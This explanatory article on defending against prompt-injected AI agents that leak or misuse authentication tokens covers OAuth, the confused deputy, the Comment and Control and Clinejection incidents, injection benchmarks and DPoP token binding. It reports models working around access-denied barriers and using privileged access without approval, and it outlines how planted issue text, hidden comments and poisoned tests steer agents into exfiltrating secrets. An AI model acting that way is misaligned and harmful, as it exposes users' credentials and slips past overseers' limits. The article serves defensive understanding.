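# Preventing prompt-injected AI agents from leaking or misusing authentication tokens

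## What authentication tokens are and how AI agents come to hold them

An authentication token is a piece of data that an online service accepts as proof that a request comes from an authorised party. Examples include access tokens, API keys and the session cookies that keep people logged in to websites. A software developer's computer usually holds many tokens, in files and settings that any program the developer starts can read. Those programs now include AI agents, in which a language model decides what to do next and then does it, often by running commands. Agents read a lot of material that their users did not write, and text planted in that material can steer them, which is called prompt injection. When an agent runs with its user's tokens, an attacker who plants a few sentences where the agent will read them may be able to use those tokens too.

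Many existing protections are designed to stop a thief from using a stolen token on another computer. It is harder to stop an agent from misusing a token within a session that the service already trusts.

### Why services issue tokens

The basic web protocol does not connect a request with the login that came before it. A service therefore checks the password once, along with any second factor, and returns a token that the browser or app attaches to later requests in place of the password. The password is then sent less often, and the service can cancel the token without making the user choose a new password.

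Tokens are more useful still when a program acts for a person at a service that somebody else runs. People used to give the program their password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this. The program has to store the password, typically in clear text, and it gets far more access than it needs. The user can cut off one program only by changing the password, which cuts off all the others too. A break-in at any one program exposes everything the password protects. Under the OAuth standard, the program gets its own token instead.

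OAuth has four roles. The person who can grant access to the data is the resource owner, and the program that wants access is the client. The authorization server checks who the person is and issues tokens. The resource server holds the data and accepts the tokens, usually through an API, an interface meant for programs. Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt (2026), in *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*, a draft revision that keeps these roles, give the example of a person who lets a financial management service read their transaction history at a bank. One access token comes into being and does its work like this:

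1. The financial service (the client) sends the person's browser to the bank's authorization server, along with its own identifier, the access it wants and the address to which the browser should return.
2. The authorization server asks the person to log in and to approve or refuse the request. Only the bank sees the password.
3. If the person approves, the authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a single-use authorization code, which should expire within ten minutes.
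4. The client sends the code directly to the authorization server and receives an access token in return, sometimes with a refresh token. The access token does not pass through the browser.
5. The client asks the bank's API (the resource server) for the transactions and attaches the access token. The resource server checks the token and returns the data.

When the access token expires, the resource server refuses it. The client then exchanges the refresh token for a new access token at the authorization server, so the user doesn't have to log in again. The client never sends a refresh token to a resource server.

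A token is also limited by its scope, which is the set of actions it permits, such as reading transactions but not making payments, and by its audience, which is the service or services that may accept it. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, by Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, advises giving each token the minimum privileges its application needs and having the resource server check these limits on every request. Hardt and colleagues explain that the authorization server evaluates policy when it creates the token, so the resource server can then validate the token without reconsidering the original decision. This greatly reduces the work a large system must do, but it also means that a request with a valid token normally succeeds if it is within the token's scope, whatever the reason for the request.

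### Bearer tokens and other credentials

Most access tokens are bearer tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that any holder can use in the same ways as any other holder, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. In practice, the token is a string of characters in a request header, and anyone who copies the string gets the same access.

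Jones and Hardt therefore consider keeping bearer tokens from leaking the main security task, and their other recommendations follow from it. Clients should always use encrypted connections and keep tokens out of web addresses, because browsers and servers record addresses in histories and logs. Servers should issue tokens that last an hour or less, so that a leaked one soon expires. The short lifetime helps less when a refresh token is stored in the same file.

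Agents come across several other credentials besides OAuth tokens:

| Credential | How it works | How long it usually lasts | What a copy gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access token | The client sends it with each API request | Minutes to hours | The client's access, until expiry |
| Refresh token | The client exchanges it for new access tokens | Days to months | New access tokens, if the authorization server accepts it from the copier |
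| API key | A fixed string that a service issues to a developer or program, which sends it with each request | Often until someone revokes it | Everything the key permits |
| Session cookie | A string that a website gives the browser after login and the browser returns with each request | Hours to weeks | The logged-in account, usually without a password or second factor |
| SSH key | A private key that signs a login to a remote computer or code host | Until someone removes the matching public key from the server | Logins as the owner, unless a passphrase protects the file |

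SSH is a protocol for logging in to remote computers. Unlike the other credentials, an SSH private key never crosses the network. The user's computer signs a piece of data with the key and the server checks the signature, so someone watching the connection learns nothing they can reuse. But the key commonly sits in an ordinary file, and a copy of that file works as well as the original.

### Why an agent's commands carry its user's authority

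A shell is a program that runs other programs in response to typed commands. An agent with shell access is a language model connected to a shell. The model reads the task and produces a command, the surrounding software runs it and returns the output, and the model chooses the next command. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in daily programming. A developer types an instruction such as "add a new feature", and the assistant reads the project's files, makes a plan, opens the terminal and starts installing packages, running tests and changing code.

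Those commands normally run under the developer's user account, because a program passes its account on to any program it starts. When a command tries to open a file, the operating system checks whether the account may open it, but it cannot check whether the developer or a language model chose the command. An agent started in a developer's terminal can therefore open the developer's files, including the SSH keys and credential files in the home directory. It usually also inherits the terminal's environment variables, which are named values that a program passes to the programs it starts. Developers often keep API keys in these variables.

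Agents can also use tools that are already logged in. Command-line programs for code hosts and cloud providers require a login once, save a token, and attach it to every later request. An agent that runs one of these programs acts through the developer's account without needing to see the token. People run agents this way largely because it is convenient. An agent needs some authority to publish code or inspect a cloud server, and the developer's is already available.

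In 2012, Hardt expected that tokens in programs on the user's own device could receive "an acceptable level of protection", and that some platforms might shield the tokens from other applications on the same device. This expectation does not hold well for an agent with a shell, which can start the application that owns the token or read the application's files under the same account.

Vendors have added restrictions, with different defaults. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, has a sandbox that uses the operating system to limit which files and network addresses shell commands can reach. The sandbox is off by default. When it is on, commands can still read almost the entire computer, including credential files, until the user lists the files and variables to protect. Claude Code also has permission rules, and interactive sessions normally start in a mode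 where a second model reviews actions and blocks those it judges unsafe. These checks can stop a command from running, but they don't limit what it can reach once it is running. On Linux, Anthropic notes, Claude Code stores its own API keys and tokens in a file that only the user's account can read. An unsandboxed command running under that account can still read the file.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, is more restricted by default. According to OpenAI's documentation, it runs local commands in a constrained environment and needs approval when a task requires more access. The default local mode also keeps the network off until the user enables it. So although agents commonly have the user's full authority, vendors and users choose whether to grant it.

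### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that an AI system reads and follows as if its user had written it. In the direct form, the attacker types the text into the system. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* gives the example of Kevin Liu, a Stanford student who got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its hidden instructions by telling it to ignore them. In the indirect form, the attacker has no access to the system and leaves the text where the system will later read it. The indirect form is the main concern for tokens because the writer of a web page or bug report doesn't have the user's credentials, while someone typing into their own agent already does.

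*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, an article by David C that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, illustrates the indirect form with a recruiting system. The system asks a language model to score a candidate's CV, in which the candidate has hidden a line telling the model to approve it. The model may well comply. The article mainly compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command in the site's database. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

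A language model has no equivalent separation. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of any file all reach it as one sequence of text, from which it predicts the next token. (Here a token is a fragment of text, often part of a word, not an authentication token.) Developers can train a model to give priority to certain instructions, or mark which passages are data. David C accepts that such measures make attacks harder. But nothing in how the model works enforces the distinction they teach, and he thinks there is a good chance that no one will ever fully fix prompt injection. We can't tell from this argument how often attacks will succeed, but it is still a strong reason not to rely on the model's judgement alone to protect credentials, because an attacker can keep rewording a failed attempt and trying again.

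A successful injection can make a coding agent run a command, whereas a chatbot only produces bad text, which the user can read and reject. Liu and colleagues planted 314 test instructions in rule files, which hold a project's conventions for coding assistants, and gave Cursor and GitHub Copilot ordinary programming tasks. Between 41% and 84% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the setup, and the test measured commands the assistants actually ran. Those tools and models date from 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to current products.

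### The confused deputy

Security engineers named this kind of failure the "confused deputy" long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, had permission to write to its own directory, where it kept a file of usage statistics. The company's billing file was also in that directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user who had learned the billing file's name gave it to the compiler. The user probably had no right to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the company's billing records.

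Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the operators and the user, and no way to keep them apart. The term "confused deputy" now means a program with legitimate authority that is induced by someone without that authority to use it for them. Hardy argued that checking for forbidden file names would not have worked, because the compiler's developers could not know which files would turn out to be sensitive. He proposed using capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would use only that permission when writing the output.

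An agent with its user's tokens is the same kind of deputy, but the problem is worse. Hardy's compiler followed its code exactly, and a programmer could go back and state which authority applied to each write. In an agent, a model decides what to do, and it cannot reliably tell whose wishes it is carrying out. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies for this reason. He advises designers to assume that an attacker may be able to use any tool the model can call, and to limit the damage with safeguards that do not depend on a model.

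### Exfiltration and misuse in place

Exfiltration is one of two harms that can follow when an agent acts on planted text. Suppose an agent is working through a project's bug reports, and text planted in one of them leads it to copy an access token from an environment variable and send it to the attacker. If it is a bearer token, the attacker can use it from any computer, long after the agent has stopped, until the token expires or someone revokes it.

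Misuse in place leaves the token where it is. The same bug report might lead the agent to make a private code repository public, using a tool the developer logged in to weeks ago. The request comes from the developer's own computer with a valid token, so to the service it may look like any other request from that developer. Using the user's token to send private documents to an attacker also counts as misuse in place, because the token itself is not sent.

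A sender-constrained token directly addresses exfiltration because a service accepts it only with proof that the sender can use a particular private key. Misuse in place fits the standards' threat model less well. Lodderstedt and colleagues list five kinds of attacker that OAuth should withstand, including people who run malicious websites, people who control the network, and people who have obtained an access token. The list doesn't include a legitimate client that holds its own valid token and follows instructions in an attacker's text.

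## How injected instructions reach an agent's tokens

To exploit a token through someone else's agent, an attacker needs four things: a token the agent can reach, a way to put text in front of the model, a tool that turns the model's output into action, and a way to send the token out or use it. Ordinary software projects often provide all four. In two cases that researchers made public in 2026, Clinejection and "Comment and Control", the attacker could start with little more than an account on a code-hosting site.

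### From planted text to a usable token

On a developer's own computer, tokens sit in environment variables, credential files and logged-in tools. Both of the 2026 cases took place on GitHub Actions instead. GitHub is a site where developers store and discuss code, and Actions is its service for running routine jobs, such as testing a change or publishing a release. Each job, or workflow, runs on a temporary computer and receives the tokens it needs, which GitHub calls secrets. An agent in a workflow can usually reach at least two credentials, the API key used to pay for its language model and a GitHub token that lets it read or change the project.

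Injected instructions reach an agent through whatever it has to read. On GitHub, that includes issues (bug reports and requests) and pull requests (proposed code changes), both of which outsiders can usually submit to a public project. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* also lists emails, web pages, uploaded files and tool responses. If a workflow starts the agent whenever someone opens an issue, an attacker can choose when to attack and try again if the first attempt fails. An agent on a laptop, by contrast, reads hostile text only when its user's task happens to lead there.

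A shell then lets the model act on the text, often by running code that the model never reads. Installing a package can run a script written by the package's author, and running a test suite executes whatever the test files contain. The security researcher Adnan Khan points out in *Clinejection* (2026) that the model has no chance to inspect an install script before it runs. So a model that would refuse a direct request to send a token to a stranger may still install a stranger's package, because installing packages is normal work.

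An attacker who wants a copy of the token needs a way to get it out of the agent's environment. A network filter can stop the agent from sending it to the attacker's own server. But an agent that works on GitHub has to be able to write to GitHub, and it can leak the token through a public comment or a log the attacker can read. The attacker can also misuse the token without copying it, by getting the agent to make the harmful request with a tool it is allowed to use.

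Removing any one of these conditions stops the attack, but each also helps make the agent useful. An agent that sorts issues has to read them, for example. The one in Clinejection also had shell access, which it did not obviously need.

### Comment and Control

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, with help from Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, showed that one pattern of attack worked against three vendors' agents on GitHub Actions. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes the entry points and the vendors' responses:

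| Agent | Where the planted text was | What the researchers reached | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | The title of a pull request | Credentials, which the agent revealed in a security finding or in the workflow's log | Rated the issue critical, blocked one tool and paid $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | An issue's title and comments | A full API key | Added instructions to the model and paid $1,337 |
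| GitHub Copilot Agent (GitHub) | A comment in the page's code that readers do not see | Secrets, despite a filter on environment variables and a network firewall | Called it a known architectural limitation and paid $500 |

The Anthropic and Google agents started automatically when the text arrived. Copilot started only after someone on the project assigned it the issue, a step that offers little protection when the hostile part of the issue is invisible.

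The name "Comment and Control" is a play on "command and control", the channel an attacker uses to direct compromised computers. Here that channel was GitHub. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), a repost of Guan's article, describes agents that take in GitHub data as part of their task and run tools because of it. The stolen credentials also leave through GitHub. A firewall was a weak defence partly because the theft used the same destination as the agent's legitimate work.

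Guan doubts that the fixes go far enough. Google added prompts instructing the model to be more careful but left it with the same tools, so Guan thinks the threat has not changed. Anthropic blocked a single tool, and Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack should still work in principle with different text. He based this on the tools that remain and did not attempt a full bypass after the fix. He would have preferred Anthropic to give the review agent only the tools that a security review requires.

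More broadly, he objects that these agents keep powerful tools and production secrets in the same environment that processes strangers' text. He expects the same pattern in agents that read Slack messages, support tickets or email. That is plausible because none of the four conditions is specific to GitHub, but his team tested only the three GitHub agents.

### Clinejection

Comment and Control was a demonstration by researchers. In the Clinejection case, somebody used a stolen token.

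On 21 December 2025, the maintainers of Cline, an open-source coding agent, added a workflow in which Anthropic's Claude read each new GitHub issue and wrote a first response. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the workflow by opening an issue. The workflow put the issue's title directly into the model's prompt, and the model could run shell commands. Khan tested the flaw in a copy of the project, using his own API key, and Claude Opus 4.5 followed the injected instructions in every attempt.

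The credentials in that workflow were not especially valuable, since the maintainers had restricted its GitHub token and the only secret directly exposed was the Anthropic API key. The important tokens belonged to other workflows, which published a test version of Cline every night. All of these workflows could use the same build cache, where GitHub stores files to speed up later jobs. An attacker who controlled the issue agent could change what a publishing workflow loaded from the cache, and so run code in a workflow that held the publishing tokens. An inventory of the issue agent's own secrets would have missed this risk.

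Those nightly tokens could also publish production releases, even though the maintainers had separated the two kinds of release by name. The VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, two stores for code-editor extensions, tie a publishing token to the publisher instead of to one extension. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, Cline used one package for both the nightly and production versions of its command-line tool.

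Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach Cline. He received no substantive answer and published his findings on 9 February. The same day, Cline removed the issue agent, stopped its publishing workflows from using the cache and began replacing the tokens. On 10 February an anonymous person wrote to Khan claiming to hold working Cline credentials. Khan passed the message on, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked all the old tokens.

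Cline had deleted the wrong npm token. The page where it checked the result did not list the exposed token, so it showed no active tokens. On 17 February someone used the exposed token to publish an unauthorised version of the command-line tool. The only change was a script that installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, on the user's computer.

Likhith (2026), writing for the security company StepSecurity, reported about 4,000 downloads in the roughly eight hours before the maintainers withdrew the release. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs rated the overall impact as low because OpenClaw is not itself malicious and the script did not start its background service (The Hacker News, 2026). But the person who held the token could have published something more harmful.

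Prompt injection is the best-supported explanation for how the thief got the token. Khan saw signs that someone had tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February, before he published. He called the issue agent the most obvious way in, but he wasn't certain. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an investigation of the incident, concludes that the attacker found Khan's test material while it was publicly visible and used the injection to steal the secrets, which fits the timing.

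Cline has since moved its npm publishing to OpenID Connect, according to The Hacker News. This lets the build service prove its identity to the registry for each release and receive short-lived permission to publish, so the project doesn't need to store a long-lived publishing token. Plate advises maintainers to also disable publishing with traditional tokens, since otherwise an old token still works. The change would have prevented the events of 17 February, when the thief used a token copied at least eight days earlier. It would do less against an attacker who controls the publishing workflow while it runs, because that workflow can legitimately request permission to publish.

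To address other parts of the chain, Khan recommends limiting the issue agent to reading files and making the few GitHub calls it needs, keeping caches out of any workflow that holds release tokens, and publishing nightly versions under a separate name with separate credentials.

### Leaks without a planted instruction

Some failures look like prompt injection but need a different fix. The security company BeyondTrust found a command injection flaw in OpenAI's Codex. In command injection, ordinary program code builds a shell command out of outside text without keeping the two separate, so the shell runs part of the text as a command. The attack doesn't require a model to read the text, so training a model to resist manipulation would not help. Programmers can remove the flaw completely, as they can with SQL injection, by checking the text or by passing it to the shell strictly as data.

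An agent can also disclose data when nobody is attacking it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of the company's models in realistic workplace applications, including messaging, email and project management. The tasks had ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but each could be finished safely. GPT-6 Astra exfiltrated data at a rate of 4.3%, against 14.1% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI gave the models a policy listing the actions that need the user's approval, Sol's rate fell to 8.8%, while Astra's hardly changed, at 4.5%. OpenAI made these tasks difficult on purpose and counted data of all kinds, so the figures do not estimate how often an agent leaks a token in daily use, but they show that accidental disclosure persists in a model that resists most attacks.

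OpenAI also tested what models do when they meet a barrier such as an access-denied error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the restriction in 64% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra in 19%. The situations were mostly low-stakes, and OpenAI switched off the system-level controls that might have stopped the models. Even so, an agent that tries to get around a refusal may well try another credential if it can access one. In simulations of its staff's coding work, OpenAI found that Astra still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval. A filter that searches incoming text for hostile instructions would not catch any of this behavior.

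### How the user's request changes the risk

Early measurements, such as Liu and colleagues' 2025 study using their AIShellJack test framework, focused on the attacker's text. *Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) kept the attacks constant and varied the user's request.

The experiment used 20 real GitHub projects in four programming languages, each with a malicious script planted in it. In half of the runs, the script was in a file that the agent's task would bring up. In the other half, that file only called the script, which was stored deeper in the project. The agent had one of four jobs: installing and building the project, running its tests, fixing a reported bug, or adding a requested feature. The wording of the request and the agent's standing rules also varied. This made 48 combinations with 40 runs each, for a total of 1,920 runs. The main agent was Codex with GPT-5.4.

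Each test ran in an isolated container with a dummy secret inside. The team counted an attack as successful if the secret reached a mock server standing in for the attacker's. They also used a language model to classify, from the record of each run, whether the agent had warned the user or refused to run the script.

With the same kind of poisoned project, the leak rate varied about fivefold with the routine task the user requested. The secret leaked in 45.5% of runs when the user asked for the tests, 24.9% for installation, 14.8% for adding a feature, and 8.6% for fixing a bug.

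In a closer comparison, agents raised an alert in 30.9% of installation runs but only 8.2% of test runs, although they opened the poisoned file in most runs of both kinds. When they opened it, the secret leaked in 51.3% of test runs and 26.4% of installation runs. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the agent treats a setup file as something to check but test files as something to run. In one project, the agent noticed a suspicious install script and stopped. When asked to run the same project's tests, it read the poisoned test file, ran it, and went on fixing and rerunning tests without comment.

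The researchers put the script in a configuration file for the installation task and in a test file for the other three, so the choice of file may account for some of the difference. Running tests and fixing bugs both involved poisoned test files, so the gap between 45.5% and 8.6% is better evidence that the request itself matters.

These attacks also differ from Comment and Control in that the planted material was working code, which the agent did not have to mistake for an instruction from its user. A developer who ran the same tests by hand might have leaked the same secret. The study measures how often an agent runs hostile code that can access a secret. That problem is broader than prompt injection, so greater resistance to injected instructions would solve only part of it.

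When Zhu's team gave the agent a security rule, either not to run unverified code or to ask before making network requests, it raised more alerts, but the leak rate did not fall by a statistically significant amount. The alert often came during or after the run, when the secret had already leaked. An alert protects a token only if the surrounding software blocks the command until someone has dealt with the alert.

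The wording of the request had a smaller effect. Very short, vague requests lowered the odds of a leak by about 29% (95% confidence interval 2% to 49%). Judging by the records, this was probably because the agent did less work, not because it was more alert to danger. In one project, it made 52 tool calls and ran six test commands after a full request. After a terse one, it made 37 calls, ran two test commands and never reached the poisoned tests.

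The tasks ranked in the same order with GPT-5.5 in Codex, GPT-5.4 in the OpenCode agent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. Claude Code was the most resistant of the three. All the agents were allowed to do everything without asking, so the rates don't describe the products in their default settings. Codex, for example, keeps the network off by default, which would block the outbound route that the experiment measured.

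### What model developers report

Developers publish their own measurements in system cards, the safety reports released with new models, and the results have improved quickly. VentureBeat reported figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's February 2026 card. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency, summarised the June card for Claude Fable 5, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers Claude Opus 5. Several of the tests come from Gray Swan, a company that builds attacks on AI systems to measure their robustness. Others use GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to attack its other models.

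| Model | Test | Attack success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, extended thinking on, no safeguards | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th | VentureBeat |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% (Opus 4.8: 2.09%) | Digital Applied |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browsing, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0% (Opus 4.8: 5.5%) | The Decoder |
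| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red, indirect injection | 3.77% per attempt | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red, indirect injection | 0.21% per attempt | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 8.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0%) | OpenAI |

Google has disclosed less information of this kind. VentureBeat found no absolute success rates in the model card for Gemini 3, a model from late 2025. Google's security team treats indirect injection as an ongoing problem rather than one to solve and move on from (Gavish, 2026, *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*).

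Most comparisons between rows of this table are unreliable, because results depend heavily on the setting. Claude Opus 4.6 gave way in most scenarios on the graphical interface but withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. On the graphical interface, safeguards outside the model lowered the attack success rate at 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. The two Gray Swan rows also need care. OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, on 1,810 selected attacks from early 2026, and a fair ranking would require both companies' models to face the same attacks under the same conditions. VentureBeat compared what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta disclose and found that they differ even in the kind of safety document they publish. The safest comparisons are between a model and its predecessor on the same test, and these show large gains.

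Even if no attack succeeded in the 129 browsing scenarios, and those were a random sample of the scenarios an agent might meet, up to about 2.3% of all scenarios could still be vulnerable, at 95% confidence. They are not a random sample, because attackers look for scenarios that testers did not think of.

### Fixed and adaptive attackers

The largest obstacle to comparing results is that tests use different kinds of attacker. A fixed test uses attack texts written before the test begins, such as AIShellJack's 314 instructions. An adaptive attacker watches how the model responds, changes the text and tries again, and may also know which defence is in place and write text specifically to get around it.

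OpenAI used GPT-Red to attack GPT-5.1 in a set of indirect-injection scenarios that human testers had also attempted. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, and the humans found one in 13%. A report using only the human result would have made GPT-5.1 look far safer. A success rate therefore depends on the attacker as well as the model, and it is weak evidence of how the model would do against a better attacker.

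Fixed tests also lose value because developers train against them or against similar attacks. OpenAI has retired two of its older injection tests because recent models pass nearly everything in them. The same concern applies, less strongly, to the 0.21% for Astra. OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker of the GPT-Red type and tested it with GPT-Red's attacks, so part of the gain may be resistance to the kind of attack it was trained on. But the Gray Swan result, based on attacks developed outside OpenAI, also improved greatly, which suggests that much of the gain is real.

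Adaptive tests can overstate the risk, because a tester may have hundreds of attempts and a full view of the model's responses, while someone planting text in a bug report often sees nothing unless the attack works. A fair evaluation of a defence would report results against both adaptive and non-adaptive attacks, along with the attacker's knowledge and number of attempts. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tests defences against both kinds of attack. The gap between the two results indicates how far a defence depends on the attacker not adapting to it.

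### Why a low rate can still be a high risk

A defender has to stop every attempt, whereas an attacker needs only one success. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and that the attempts are independent. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's internal test gives *p* = 0.0021. After 100 attempts the chance that all have failed is 0.9979¹⁰⁰, or about 0.81, which leaves a 19% chance that at least one has worked. The same calculation for both OpenAI models gives:

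| Attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol (*p* = 3.77%) | GPT-6 Astra (*p* = 0.21%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8% | 0.2% |
| 15 | 44% | 3% |
| 100 | 98% | 19% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 88% |

An attacker has an even chance of at least one success after about 18 attempts on GPT-5.6 Sol and about 330 on Astra. Cutting the success rate per attempt by a factor of 18 therefore means the attacker needs about 18 times as many attempts. This helps when attempts are costly or visible, but it helps much less when a program can submit text all day and nobody looks at the failures.

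The formula assumes that attempts are independent, and the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 show that this assumption can be badly wrong. Given a 17.8% success rate for a single attempt, the formula predicts a 79% chance of success within eight attempts, but Anthropic measured 78.6% after 200. This is probably because attacks succeed almost at once in some scenarios and fail in others however often the attacker tries.

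An average failure rate hides differences between scenarios. Suppose two agents each fail on 1% of attempts on average. The first has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt in every scenario, so an attacker who makes 200 attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. The second always fails in one scenario out of a hundred and never fails in the rest, so in a randomly chosen scenario the attacker has a 1% chance of success whether they make one attempt or 200. When the chance of failure varies between scenarios but stays constant within each, the formula overstates the average risk. It can understate the risk from an adaptive attacker, whose later attempts are better than the first. The figures in the table are therefore illustrations, and a developer who wants to know how the risk actually grows with repeated attempts has to measure it, as Anthropic did.

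If 10,000 agents each read a planted text once, and each has a 0.21% chance of following it, about 21 will follow it on average, whether or not their failures are related. This average matters for attackers who will take any token they can get, because even one token can be valuable. In the Cline case, an attacker used a single publishing token to make unauthorised software available to everyone who installed the package that day.

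None of these percentages is the probability that a token leaks. TechRepublic similarly notes that OpenAI's rates count successful attacks in test environments and do not predict breaches of real systems. Even after the model follows the planted text, the agent must be able to reach a token and have a way to send or use it. The agent's owner controls both conditions, and unlike the model's judgement, they need not weaken as attempts accumulate. A thousand attempts may well redirect an agent, but it cannot copy a real credential it cannot reach. The attacker can then use the agent only for requests it is still allowed to make.

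## Proof-of-possession tokens

The npm token in the Clinejection case still worked at least eight days after someone copied it, because npm accepted it from anyone who sent it. With a proof-of-possession token, the client must also send a new signature with each request. It makes the signature with a private key that it never sends, so a copy of the token is useless without the key.

These signatures rely on a key pair. The private key produces signatures, and the matching public key can only check them. A client can therefore share its public key without helping anyone impersonate it.

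DPoP, defined in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023), is the main proof-of-possession standard for OAuth that works inside ordinary web requests. It suits programs that cannot easily use mutual TLS, an older method that depends on the encrypted connection.

### How DPoP ties a token to a key

1. The client generates a key pair and keeps the private key.
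2. The client asks the authorization server for a token in the usual way, but attaches a proof. This is a short piece of data that contains the public key and that the client has signed with the private key.
3. The authorization server checks the signature and issues a token bound to that public key. It stores a fingerprint of the key either in the token itself or in a record that the resource server can look up.
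4. For each API request, the client signs a new proof describing that request and sends it along with the token.
5. The resource server checks the proof and confirms that its public key matches the token's fingerprint.

DPoP only ensures that whoever uses a token has the same key as whoever requested it. It does not establish who the client is, because the authorization server doesn't need to know the key in advance. An attacker who steals the authorization code and redeems it first could therefore bind the token to their own key. To prevent this, the client can send its key's fingerprint with the original authorization request, and the server then refuses the code from anyone using a different key.

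Refresh tokens need protection too, since they usually last longer than access tokens. Many programs on a user's computer are public clients, which have no credentials of their own at the authorization server. When a public client uses DPoP, the server must bind its refresh token to the key as well. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend sender-constrained access tokens in general, but for public clients' refresh tokens they require the server to either bind the tokens to the client or replace them after each use.

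### One request, step by step

A proof uses the JSON Web Token (JWT) format, a common format for signed data made up of named values called claims. The table uses an example from the standard, in which a client reads data from the server resource.example.org. The hash in the fifth row is a short value calculated from the access token, and a different token would almost certainly give a different hash.

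| Claim | Example value | What it records | What the server checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| `jti` | `e1j3V_bKic8-LAEB` | A unique identifier for the proof | Whether it has seen the identifier before, if it keeps a list |
| `htm` | `GET` | The request's method (`GET` reads data) | That the actual method is the same |
| `htu` | `resource.example.org/protectedresource` | The address, without any query | That the actual address is the same |
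| `iat` | `1562262618`, or 17:50:18 UTC on 4 July 2019 | When the client made the proof | That the proof is recent |
| `ath` | `fUHy…mQEo` | A hash of the access token | That the token in the request has this hash |
| `nonce` | Absent here | A value the server supplied earlier | That the value is one it issued recently |

Suppose the request arrives at 17:50:19 with the access token `Kz~8…gxU`. The server verifies the signature using the public key in the proof. It confirms that the method and address in the proof match the request and that the proof is one second old. It then hashes the access token and gets `fUHy…mQEo`, which matches the hash in the proof.

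After confirming that the proof is genuine and belongs with this token, the server checks whether the right key signed it. The token's record shows that the token is valid from 17:50:11 to 18:50:16 and belongs to the key with the fingerprint `0ZcO…uA4I`. The server calculates the fingerprint of the public key in the proof, gets the same result and returns the data. The standard also requires the server to reject proofs that are malformed, use an unsuitable signature algorithm or mistakenly include the private key.

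### Why a copied token fails

Suppose planted text leads an agent to post the key-bound token `Kz~8…gxU` in a public comment, and a thief copies it. The server refuses the token if the thief sends it without proof of holding the key. Relabelling it as a bearer token doesn't help, because a server that accepts both kinds must reject a bound token sent as a bearer token.

The thief could also create a new key pair and sign a proof with it. The signature would be valid, but the key's fingerprint would not be `0ZcO…uA4I`. If the thief put the real client's public key in the proof instead, the fingerprint would match but the signature check would fail, because only the client's private key can produce a signature that verifies with that public key.

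DPoP also helps when the thief runs one of the services the client uses. A client has to give its access token to every API it calls, and a malicious API could try to use a bearer token at the others. With DPoP, the API receives a proof that is valid only for its own address. Fett and colleagues note that limiting each token's audience can prevent the same attack, but that many organisations have found this too cumbersome. The protection could be useful for agents that connect to tools from many companies.

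This protection depends on the resource server checking the proof. A server that supports only bearer tokens would probably ignore the fingerprint and accept a DPoP-bound token as a bearer token. This lets an organisation upgrade its APIs gradually, but a thief can still use a copied token at any API within the token's audience that hasn't been upgraded.

### Replayed proofs

Someone who obtains a complete request, for example from a server log that records too much, has both the token and the proof. They could resend them and pass most of the checks while the proof is still recent. The standard therefore requires servers to accept a proof only for a limited time, preferably seconds or minutes, so an attacker who reads the log the next day can't use the token or the proof.

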